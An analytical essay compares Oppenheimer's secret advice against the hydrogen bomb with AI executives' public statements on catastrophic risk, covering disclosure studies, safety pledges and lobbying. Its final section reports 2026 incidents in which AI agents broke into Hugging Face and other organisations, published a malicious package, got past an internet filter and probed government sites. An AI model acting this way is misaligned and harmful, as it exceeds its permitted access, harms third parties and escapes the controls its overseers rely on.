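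Oppenheimer was a poor witness in his own defence. TIME's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reported that he had suggested the committee's opposition was qualified and not permanent, but had to admit under cross-examination that the statement he signed opposed the whole programme. The government's lawyer then produced a letter that Glenn Seaborg, the adviser who missed the 1949 meeting, had written before it. Seaborg deplored the prospect of a great effort on the hydrogen bomb but could not conclude that the country should hold back. Oppenheimer's covering letter to the commission had said of Seaborg only that he was in Europe.

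Oppenheimer also admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviets. Teller testified that Oppenheimer's actions had often seemed "confused and complicated" to him, and that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands.

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and kept secrets unusually well, but it recommended by two to one against restoring his clearance. According to TIME's *A Matter of Character*, the majority found his conduct on the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt". They also worried that he might have gone beyond a scientific adviser's role by using his influence on matters that weren't purely technical. This was unfair, since the commission had asked his committee whether the nation would use such a weapon. The dissenting member, Ward Evans, said that Oppenheimer had not hindered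 the bomb. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, also said he did not think there had been any delay.

On 29 June 1954, a day before Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to expire, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring his security clearance. The majority, including Strauss, based their decision on his associations and on "fundamental defects in his 'character'", not on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Smyth, the only dissenter, wrote that Oppenheimer's "powerful personal enemies" had enthusiastically helped to collect the evidence.

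Oppenheimer's lie in 1943 was evidence about his honesty, and the commission could reasonably care about it. But the commission had reviewed his file and cleared him in 1947, with Strauss's approval. By 1954 Oppenheimer had opposed Strauss on the most important weapon of the period, so character alone is unlikely to explain why the case came back. In 2022 the US Secretary of Energy annulled the 1954 decision, citing a flawed and unfair process.

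The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the council of the American Physical Society had warned on 12 June that an adviser who feared for his position might give "politically safe" advice instead of technically sound advice. At the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, 214 scientists signed a letter to the commission.

It is hard to know how often advisers kept quiet afterwards, because unspoken advice leaves no record. Some still dissented. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower's science advisers, including Rabi and York, supported a nuclear test ban that Teller and Strauss opposed. But they were protected by a president who wanted to hear the case for a ban, and advisers without that protection had more reason to be careful.

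### Would restraint have worked?

York argued in 1975 that the United States would have lost very little by following the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have carried on despite American restraint. In August 1953 they tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and yielded a few hundred kilotons. The Americans could already match it, since they had tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons in November 1952.

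York thought that if the United States had followed the advice, the Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off an American crash programme with better computers and wider support than the real one had in 1950. If that programme had taken as long as the real one took from Truman's decision to the Mike test, the first American superbomb would have come by about April 1956, and York thought it might have come a few months sooner. For the Soviet superbomb, he used the date of the first actual test of a true one, November 1955, but he thought the Soviets would probably have needed years longer without the stimulus of Mike.

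| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the Soviets would have been ahead by only a few months. Going from a first test to a large number of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States could produce them faster. It also had more than a thousand atomic bombs by 1953, roughly ten times the Soviet number. In the best case, the superbomb would have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to negotiate about it. York thought the chance of that was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

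The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, had a better view of the Soviet side. He began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and his police chief Lavrenty Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up. He believed they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and hurried on. Sakharov was inferring their thoughts, but he had no reason to flatter the Americans who built the bomb or the leaders he had served.

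If Sakharov was right, the committee's hope of setting an example was mistaken. York's argument still holds, because it didn't rely on Soviet restraint. It depends more on whether the Mike test helped the Soviets. York suggested that they might have learned something from its fallout, but Sakharov recalled that when he and a colleague gathered snow to look for traces, a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. The Soviets still knew that the Americans had produced an enormous explosion, and may have inferred that a better design existed.

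York also wrote with knowledge that Truman did not have. In January 1950 nobody could tell the President how close the Soviets were to a hydrogen bomb, and Strauss thought they might already be well along. York's estimates are also about weapons, so they don't address Dean's worry about how Western Europe would react. I would still expect restraint to have done fairly little harm, mainly because the American stockpile was so large.

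Restraint would have carried little risk, but it would probably have kept the world free of superbombs for only a few years. The advisers could at most hold back their own country, and Truman's decision showed that Oppenheimer's private conscience was not enough to do even that. Restraining both countries would have required Soviet agreement, or a way to detect when the Soviets broke their word. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a pledge that other countries could check by watching for tests, and Dean and Strauss had wanted to sound out Moscow first. According to The New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised the idea of a halt with the other. Stalin would probably have refused or cheated, but a Soviet test would have exposed the cheating, and the United States would still have had its atomic bombs while it caught up.

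## What do AI executives say in public about risk?

AI executives warn about risk on podcasts, in blog posts and at Senate hearings, so anyone can compare what they say now with what they said ten years ago. Oppenheimer's committee, by contrast, advised against the hydrogen bomb in secret, and for years the public heard little of its reasons. Nearly all of the executives were running or founding AI companies when they spoke, so their words are better evidence of how they reason in public than of what they privately believe.

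### The leaders who warned

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but said that "great companies" would come first. Asked in January 2023 for his worst case, he answered, "Lights out for all of us." The journalist Garrison Lovely collected these quotations in his newsletter, Obsolete.

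In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not. The statement contained no estimate of the probability of extinction and no demand that anyone stop anything, so people with very different plans could agree to it.

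The same month, Altman urged senators to introduce federal licences and outside audits for AI, according to a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. He meant these for future models and did not think existing ones were dangerous. In November 2023, days before his board dismissed him over doubts about his candour, he said that the next couple of generations of models would probably not need heavy regulation either.

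In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI if companies needed the government's approval. Models were much stronger by then than in 2023, so on his original reasoning the case for licences had grown, though his two views were consistent if he thought the new models were still too weak to need one. Since his earlier testimony, Donald Trump had withdrawn his predecessor's order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that alarmed its American rivals. Those changes may be good reasons to oppose licences, but a leader who gives up a safeguard for the sake of competition should explain how he now weighs the danger that made him ask for it.

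Altman's writing grew more cheerful over the same period. In *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay, he mentioned only one danger, disruption to jobs, and in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI, where he is chief executive, was less mild in a November 2025 statement, in which it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down.

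Amodei also became more hopeful for a while. In 2023 he warned Congress that within two or three years AI could enable people to create biological weapons, and that October he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. A year later he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, which Lovely thinks was partly a reply to his reputation as a doomer. In November 2024 Amodei told an interviewer that people should find ways to measure the risks with little disruption to economic progress, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

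In 2025 Amodei returned to darker warnings, saying that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he warned of "real danger" and doubted that humanity's institutions were ready for such power, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who is so slow that he takes a whole day to say hello.

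Hassabis has changed his public position least. In October 2023 he said that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In 2025 he compared AI with nuclear energy, which people can use for good or for terrible destruction, and called deception by AI models "incredibly dangerous". By contrast, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

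Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Later that year he launched xAI to train such systems. In September 2023 he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, and in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent. In November 2025 he predicted that AI, not humans, would be in charge in the long run.

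### The leaders who reassured

In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he replied "more hysterical". He argued that people built planes before they worked on flight safety, and that they would never have flown if they had put safety first. That comparison only works for accidents that leave survivors and wreckage to learn from, and the interviewer had asked about one that nobody survives. In April 2024 Zuckerberg was more precise, saying that nothing the field would produce in the next year came close to posing an existential risk, and that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI.

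Nadella said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that people should start with uses in which humans are clearly in charge. Four months later he said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, even quickly, because it could bring abundance to everyone. He recalled that the industrial revolution came very late to the part of the world where he grew up. The harm caused by delay is a serious moral consideration, but it isn't a reason to think people will stay in control of AI, which was his earlier concern.

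Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told a journalist profiling him in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never once worried about it. According to the profile, he also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human involved, which seems inconsistent with the microwave comparison.

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said almost nothing in public about extreme risk. The Chinese government reportedly told the company not to speak to the media without approval, so his silence is poor evidence of what he thinks. Others in Chinese AI have spoken more openly. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, warned that AI would shake society to its core by freeing people from work. A month earlier Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports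 it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The Future of Life Institute turned this sort of evidence into an indicator of how openly companies and their leaders talk about extreme risk. It published editions in summer and late 2025.

| Company | The company's own communications | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raise extreme risks regularly, without prompting | The same |
| OpenAI | Raise them sometimes | Altman has become more optimistic |
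| Google DeepMind | Raise them rarely | Hassabis raises them regularly; Google's own leaders do not |
| Meta | Raise them rarely | Zuckerberg and his then chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued against such fears |
| xAI | Do not raise them | Musk has raised them for years |
| DeepSeek | Did not raise them at first; staff began to in late 2025 | Liang rarely speaks |
| Z.ai | Rarely or never raise them | Zhang has raised them more often |
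| Alibaba | Raise them rarely | The same |

The indicator gives credit for talking about danger, whether or not the speaker is right, so a leader who exaggerated would score well. It is most useful for showing the gap between the two columns. For example, Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, yet his company told the public nothing about extreme risks.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

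In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Less than two years earlier, he had called slowing down the last thing anyone wanted to do. The week before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI might end humanity by the end of the decade.

His two reasons were that AI systems were beginning to help improve themselves and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he said he had not backed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. This looks like moral deliberation in the proper sense, because he cited new evidence and changed his position in the direction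 it supported.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes Amodei's three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they develop new capabilities. Amodei wanted exemptions from competition law for this, since such agreements between rivals can count as collusion. Third, governments would extend the arrangement to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

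Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A day later he added that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law, though he would welcome federal safety requirements. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Hassabis saying the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". He thought the details still needed work, and he linked the plan to his company's call for an industry standards body. Nadella supported independent auditors but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and did not want a handful of companies to control the technology.

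These leaders had agreed to different things. Altman agreed to one step that his company could take by itself, Musk agreed to nothing specific, and nobody said what speed would be slow enough.

Altman and Huang gave fuller answers at a conference in San Francisco the following Tuesday, according to the Financial Express. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He advised companies to run as fast as they could, but to pause if they felt that a product was unsafe or that they were losing control. He saw no need for new regulation. Boeing's managers would probably have agreed with this advice in 2016, but it works only if the person in charge notices the danger in time.

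Altman compared AI accidents with aviation accidents, which make later flights safer, but clarified that he was not equating the Hugging Face break-in with a plane crash. He criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are. He named nobody, but the remark fits the later steps of Amodei's plan. He also said, "The world should trust we are going to do the right thing". It is a little strange that he asked for trust, because he had agreed to admit Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would let outsiders check whether it was deserved.

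President Trump rejected the whole idea, calling the fears about AI a hoax and writing that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. The second and third steps of Amodei's plan need governments, so these replies mattered more to the plan than Musk's approval did.

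### What can a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe mean?

Amodei and Musk have been the most willing of these leaders to give a number. Their figures are similar but measure different things. Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. He included model failures, misuse by people or states, wars that AI provokes, and societies that cannot cope. Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent, but did not define the phrase. Neither man gave a date, and neither figure is the chance that everyone dies.

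Such a number expresses a degree of belief, because nobody can get it by counting past cases the way an insurer does with car crashes. If someone gives each of hundreds of forecasts a 10 per cent chance, others can check whether about one in ten comes true, but nobody can build up such a record with forecasts of the end of civilisation.

But leaders also make shorter-term forecasts, which give some idea of their judgement. It should be clear by 2030 whether Amodei was right about entry-level jobs. The deadline in his warning about biological weapons has already arrived, but the warning is harder to check because he said only that AI could enable people to make them, and companies have since added safeguards to prevent that.

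A single estimate of the risk also doesn't show whether the speaker's company is making it worse. Suppose one executive believes the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent with his company in business and 17 per cent without it, while another believes it is 15 per cent with his company and 13 per cent without. Both would answer "15 per cent" in an interview, although the first thinks he is reducing the danger and the second thinks he is adding to it. To judge a leader, we would need both figures, and interviewers usually ask for only one.

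The size of the number still matters, as Rabi reminded Fermi when Fermi called a 10 per cent chance remote. In Pearl Buck's doubtful story, Compton set a limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb. Amodei's lowest figure is more than 30,000 times that, though it also covers lesser disasters. People in most industries would expect someone who gave such an estimate to explain why the work should go on.

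In September 2026 *Fortune* asked Altman about a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He said he had no idea how anyone could estimate that, but that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies had to avoid taking a risk of that size. One can reject all of those figures without knowing the exact risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can tell when a company has reduced it enough, so his standard needs another test that outsiders can apply.

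### Scoring what executives write

Any selection of quotations can mislead, since writers can choose the ones that suit their view. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) tried to avoid this by choosing texts according to fixed rules and scoring them sentence by sentence. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who had power over how companies fund, build and deploy AI: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five partners at venture capital firms. In March 2025 he searched for opinion pieces, blog posts and book chapters they had published since 2017 on technology and society, each at least 750 words long. He found 32 and kept 14, two each by the seven people who had written the most and the most often.

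Only four of the seven run AI businesses: Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, are investors.

Pérez-Urbina looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology to solve society's problems. He used 12 codes to mark sentences that express it, such as a promise of a near-perfect future or a claim that technology is what drives progress, and matching codes to mark sentences that contradict it. He used ten more codes for how a writer responds to a concern about AI. Each coded sentence counted for one or two points, and he converted the totals to points per 1,000 words so that long and short texts were comparable.

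The points that favour technology make up a total called PRO. Besides expressions of the doctrine, it includes two points for proposing a technical remedy or for dismissing or minimising a concern, and one point for weaker moves such as changing the subject. The other total, ANTI, includes one point for naming a risk and two for proposing a remedy that isn't mainly technical. Two scores follow:

Adherence = PRO − ANTI

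Balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI, divided by (PRO + ANTI)

A text with positive adherence favours technology overall. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. Here is how three imaginary texts of 1,000 words would score if they contained no other coded sentences:

| Content | PRO | ANTI | Adherence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence naming a risk | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
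| The same, plus one proposing a technical remedy | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus one proposing a non-technical remedy | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

So a writer who admits a danger and offers a technical fix counts as favourable to technology. Pérez-Urbina defends this by calling the pairing "particularly insidious", because it reassures readers that the writer has heard their worries and, with enough repetition, leads them to stop considering any answer except more technology. That is a fair criticism of an essay that never mentions laws or the option of not building something.

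The score can be quite wrong, though, as a measure of whether a leader takes danger seriously. A Boeing engineer who wrote that MCAS depended on a single sensor, and that the aircraft needed a second one, would have scored +1. Many measures that might keep an AI model under control are also technical, such as better monitoring and stronger containment. The score measures how much a writer relies on technology, not how careful he is. Some of the smaller scoring choices are also debatable. For example, a writer gets a point against technology for raising a concern himself, but a point in its favour for acknowledging someone else's.

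The texts were moderately favourable to technology on average, but they varied very widely. Andreessen's two were among the most one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks about Anthropic's safety framework were at the other end. Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-perfect future with the claim that technology drives progress. Altman did so in *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that everyone's life could one day be better than anyone's is now.

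In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then offered a justification, a reassurance or a technical remedy. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no risks. Even Amodei's 2023 remarks, the most critical of technology in the collection, followed the pattern. Most people probably do this when they write about a danger they are working on, so the pattern doesn't distinguish a leader who means the warning from one who mentions it in passing.

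Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Suleyman moved the other way. This pattern could be chance. If each author's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would have risen about 23 per cent of the time. The texts also had different purposes, as Pérez-Urbina himself warns. Amodei's score rose between a speech about safeguards and an essay about what might go well, and he could have held the views in both at the same time. Pichai is a more convincing case of change because both of his texts discuss regulation. In 2020 he explained why Google thought AI needed it, while in 2025 he stressed that policy should not hold back innovation.

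The study is also limited to long written texts, none later than February 2025. Of the company heads quoted above, it scores only Altman, Amodei and Pichai. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified, and Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang did not make the final list. Pérez-Urbina also seems to have coded the texts alone, so it is unclear how far a second reader would have agreed. The texts all predate Amodei's change of position in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* would probably score well below zero, because evaluators, agreements between companies and treaties would all count as non-technical remedies.

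He also notes that 18 of his 19 leaders did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the concern for safety at the time. But four of the 18, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Scott, signed the statement on extinction two months later. They evidently thought that AI might cause human extinction but that they should still keep training it.

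OpenAI wrote far more about safety in the same years that its chief executive's essays became more optimistic. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, and "risk" went from 45 to 386. "Ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so part of the growth may only mean that OpenAI published more, and "safety" can refer to child protection as well as to extinction.

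### What companies tell their investors

Executives have less freedom in annual filings than on podcasts, because American law requires listed companies to describe the most significant risks to their business, and regulators or shareholders can sue over false or missing statements. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024.

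They then read the relevant sentences from 50 companies, with two people coding each sentence. Most of the risks were legal or competitive, such as new regulations or falling behind a rival. When the largest technology companies mentioned harm to society, they tended to attribute it to other people misusing AI and seldom to their own decisions. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities in AI systems. The 50 included Alphabet, and the head of its subsidiary Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction the year before.

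One reason for the filings' silence is that the law requires them to cover risks to the company and its investors, not to the public. Lawyers may also worry that a clear admission would help someone sue the company later. But an AI disaster large enough to kill millions would surely damage the company that caused it, so the legal requirement doesn't fully explain the silence.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond annual reports and beyond the United States. They studied 539 public documents, including policies and website pages, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They checked whether each company publicly acknowledged any of 24 kinds of AI risk, even if it said nothing about dealing with them. Of the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. They estimated that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged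 none, with a margin of about eight points either way.

Saeri and his colleagues compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts, who ranked dangerous capabilities and competitive racing among the most severe risks. Almost no company acknowledged either. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

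The study leaves out private companies, including some of the most advanced developers. Most of its documents were collected in early 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. A company may also manage a risk without announcing it. Even so, leaders who warn of catastrophe are clearly unusual among the heads of large companies.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI executives warn of disaster because it helps sell their products. On this view, a system that might overpower humanity must be impressive, so customers and investors will want it. Another version of this criticism is that talk of extinction draws lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information.

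Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this reasoning out step by step and found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the hype or the investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings, since it both attracted investors and gave people something to worry about. They add that more money for AI needn't draw attention away from present harms. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the argument, but critics would still need to show that the warnings had the effect those critics claim.

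In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Lovely proposed a different test. If fear of extinction were good for business, the leaders with the most to gain should be spreading it. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Among their current heads, Lovely found that only Musk had said explicitly that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang played the danger down. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compared AI to a microwave oven during a two-year period in which the company's value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits without mentioning extinction.

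Altman and Amodei also became more hopeful in 2023 and 2024, while their companies were growing fast. If their warnings had been advertising, they would probably have issued more of them. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation put pressure on the two men, though he acknowledges that they may simply have changed their minds.

His evidence counts strongly against an industry-wide plan. It counts less against the suspicion that warnings help a particular company because, as one of his readers replied, firms have different market strategies. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and would lose from any slowdown, so Huang has a financial reason to reassure people. Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for being careful, so Amodei may have a financial reason to warn them. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings for this reason should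 discount Huang's reassurances equally.

The oldest statements are the hardest to explain as salesmanship, because Musk in 2014 and Altman in early 2015 had no AI model to sell, although their warnings may have helped them recruit researchers for OpenAI. Lovely also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the matter privately with the people involved and thought their worry was usually genuine. The employee is anonymous and hardly neutral, but Lovely's own reporting had left him with the same impression.

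Amodei's essays of 2026 came at a more convenient time. Quartz observed that the January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". By September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was also winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company in front gives up less than its rivals when everyone agrees to slow down. But calling for a slowdown is a risky way to sell shares, since buyers may not want a company whose chief executive says it is moving too fast. Altman went further in one respect by telling *Fortune* that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year. Putting off a share sale is a bigger sacrifice than sending a message of support, though a company may have other reasons to do it.

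Karpf is willing to assume Amodei's concern is genuine, but he still wants people to take the essay "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". That conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because if the danger is as great as Amodei says, even a sincere executive is deciding how much of it other people face.

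## Do the companies' decisions match what their leaders say?

A leader who fears what his company is building should at some point act differently because of it, as Umoh observed after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. The strongest evidence of that fear is a decision that loses the company time or money when nobody is forcing it to act. Stopping work only after the company's models have broken into somebody else's computers is weaker evidence, because a leader who cared only about lawsuits might have done the same.

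### Computing power for safety research

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over four years. No incident had prompted this. Chips were scarce, so the promise looked like a substantial sacrifice.

The pledge was smaller than it looked, because the 20 per cent applied to a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, the same amount would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. OpenAI doesn't seem to have provided even that. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team never got close to its share and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned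 that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

ChatGPT's users needed the same chips, so any chief executive in Sam Altman's place would have been tempted. None of his rivals had promised a figure, so we can't tell whether Amodei or Demis Hassabis would have kept such a promise. OpenAI gave no timetable, and nobody outside the company could check what the team received. Managers could therefore break the promise by refusing one request at a time, perhaps without anyone at OpenAI deciding to break it.

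### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

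No incident forced the change, and it let Anthropic avoid a halt that could have been very expensive. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI and made the pledge anyway. By the time of the change, its models were much more capable, so the pledge was more likely to require a halt. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it still hoped rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and that too few of them did.

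OpenAI had already done something similar in April 2025, when it revised its own framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Altman and Amodei have very different reputations, but under the same competition both their companies made their safety rules depend on what others did. Most people in their position would probably have done the same.

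### Lobbying

OpenAI at first lobbied for much less regulation than its chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to want. In 2022 it urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, according to documents that TIME obtained. The next year Altman asked American senators to introduce federal licensing for AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. The bill was much milder than licensing, but OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.

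Amodei's company also tried to weaken the bill by asking lawmakers to limit the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers accepted several of the company's changes, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his company xAI, while Google and Meta opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill.

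In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a weaker California law, SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements instead. Its president, Greg Brockman, became a major donor to a political group that campaigns against strict state laws on AI, though he gave the money personally. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

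On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. This may have been a change of mind, but it also fits what the company wanted before, since a national law could replace the state laws it disliked.

Leaders lobbied differently on the same bill, but their companies' interests also differed. Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so the law required few changes from it while also binding its rivals. Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain by self-interest, but he has said very little about how xAI would meet such rules.

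### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face was the first to report the attack, announcing on 16 July that somebody had broken into its platform. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a security test had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems.

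The companies then made a series of costly decisions.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | What came before it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Lost training time; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training for several weeks | Announced 31 August | The three break-ins by its own models | Lost training time |
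| Meta delays a model in its Muse series | Disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | A later launch |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September | Open-ended delay |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed 28 September | Poor results in internal tests | A release planned for October |
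| Anthropic cuts live internet access from all its internal evaluations | Announced 9 October | A further batch of less serious incidents | Probably slower or less realistic tests |

Altman and Amodei both responded to the break-ins by pausing the riskiest work and tightening security. Almost any chief executive would have done something similar, because the victims were real companies and regulators were watching. The timing of the restart is probably better evidence of a leader's judgement. Within a month of OpenAI restarting its largest run, another agent had evaded the company's controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites, but either way the August measures had not been enough.

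Anthropic's October decision went further than its August one. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes the company as saying that none of its internal evaluations would have live internet access until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That at least gives outsiders a condition to hold the company to, although Anthropic itself will judge when the condition has been met.

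Meta's delay and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of caution, because neither company was responding to harm the model had already done. But OpenAI was under Senate investigation by late September, so fear of regulators could explain its decision just as well. The decision would have been stronger evidence of caution if the same test results had come in a year earlier, when few people were watching.

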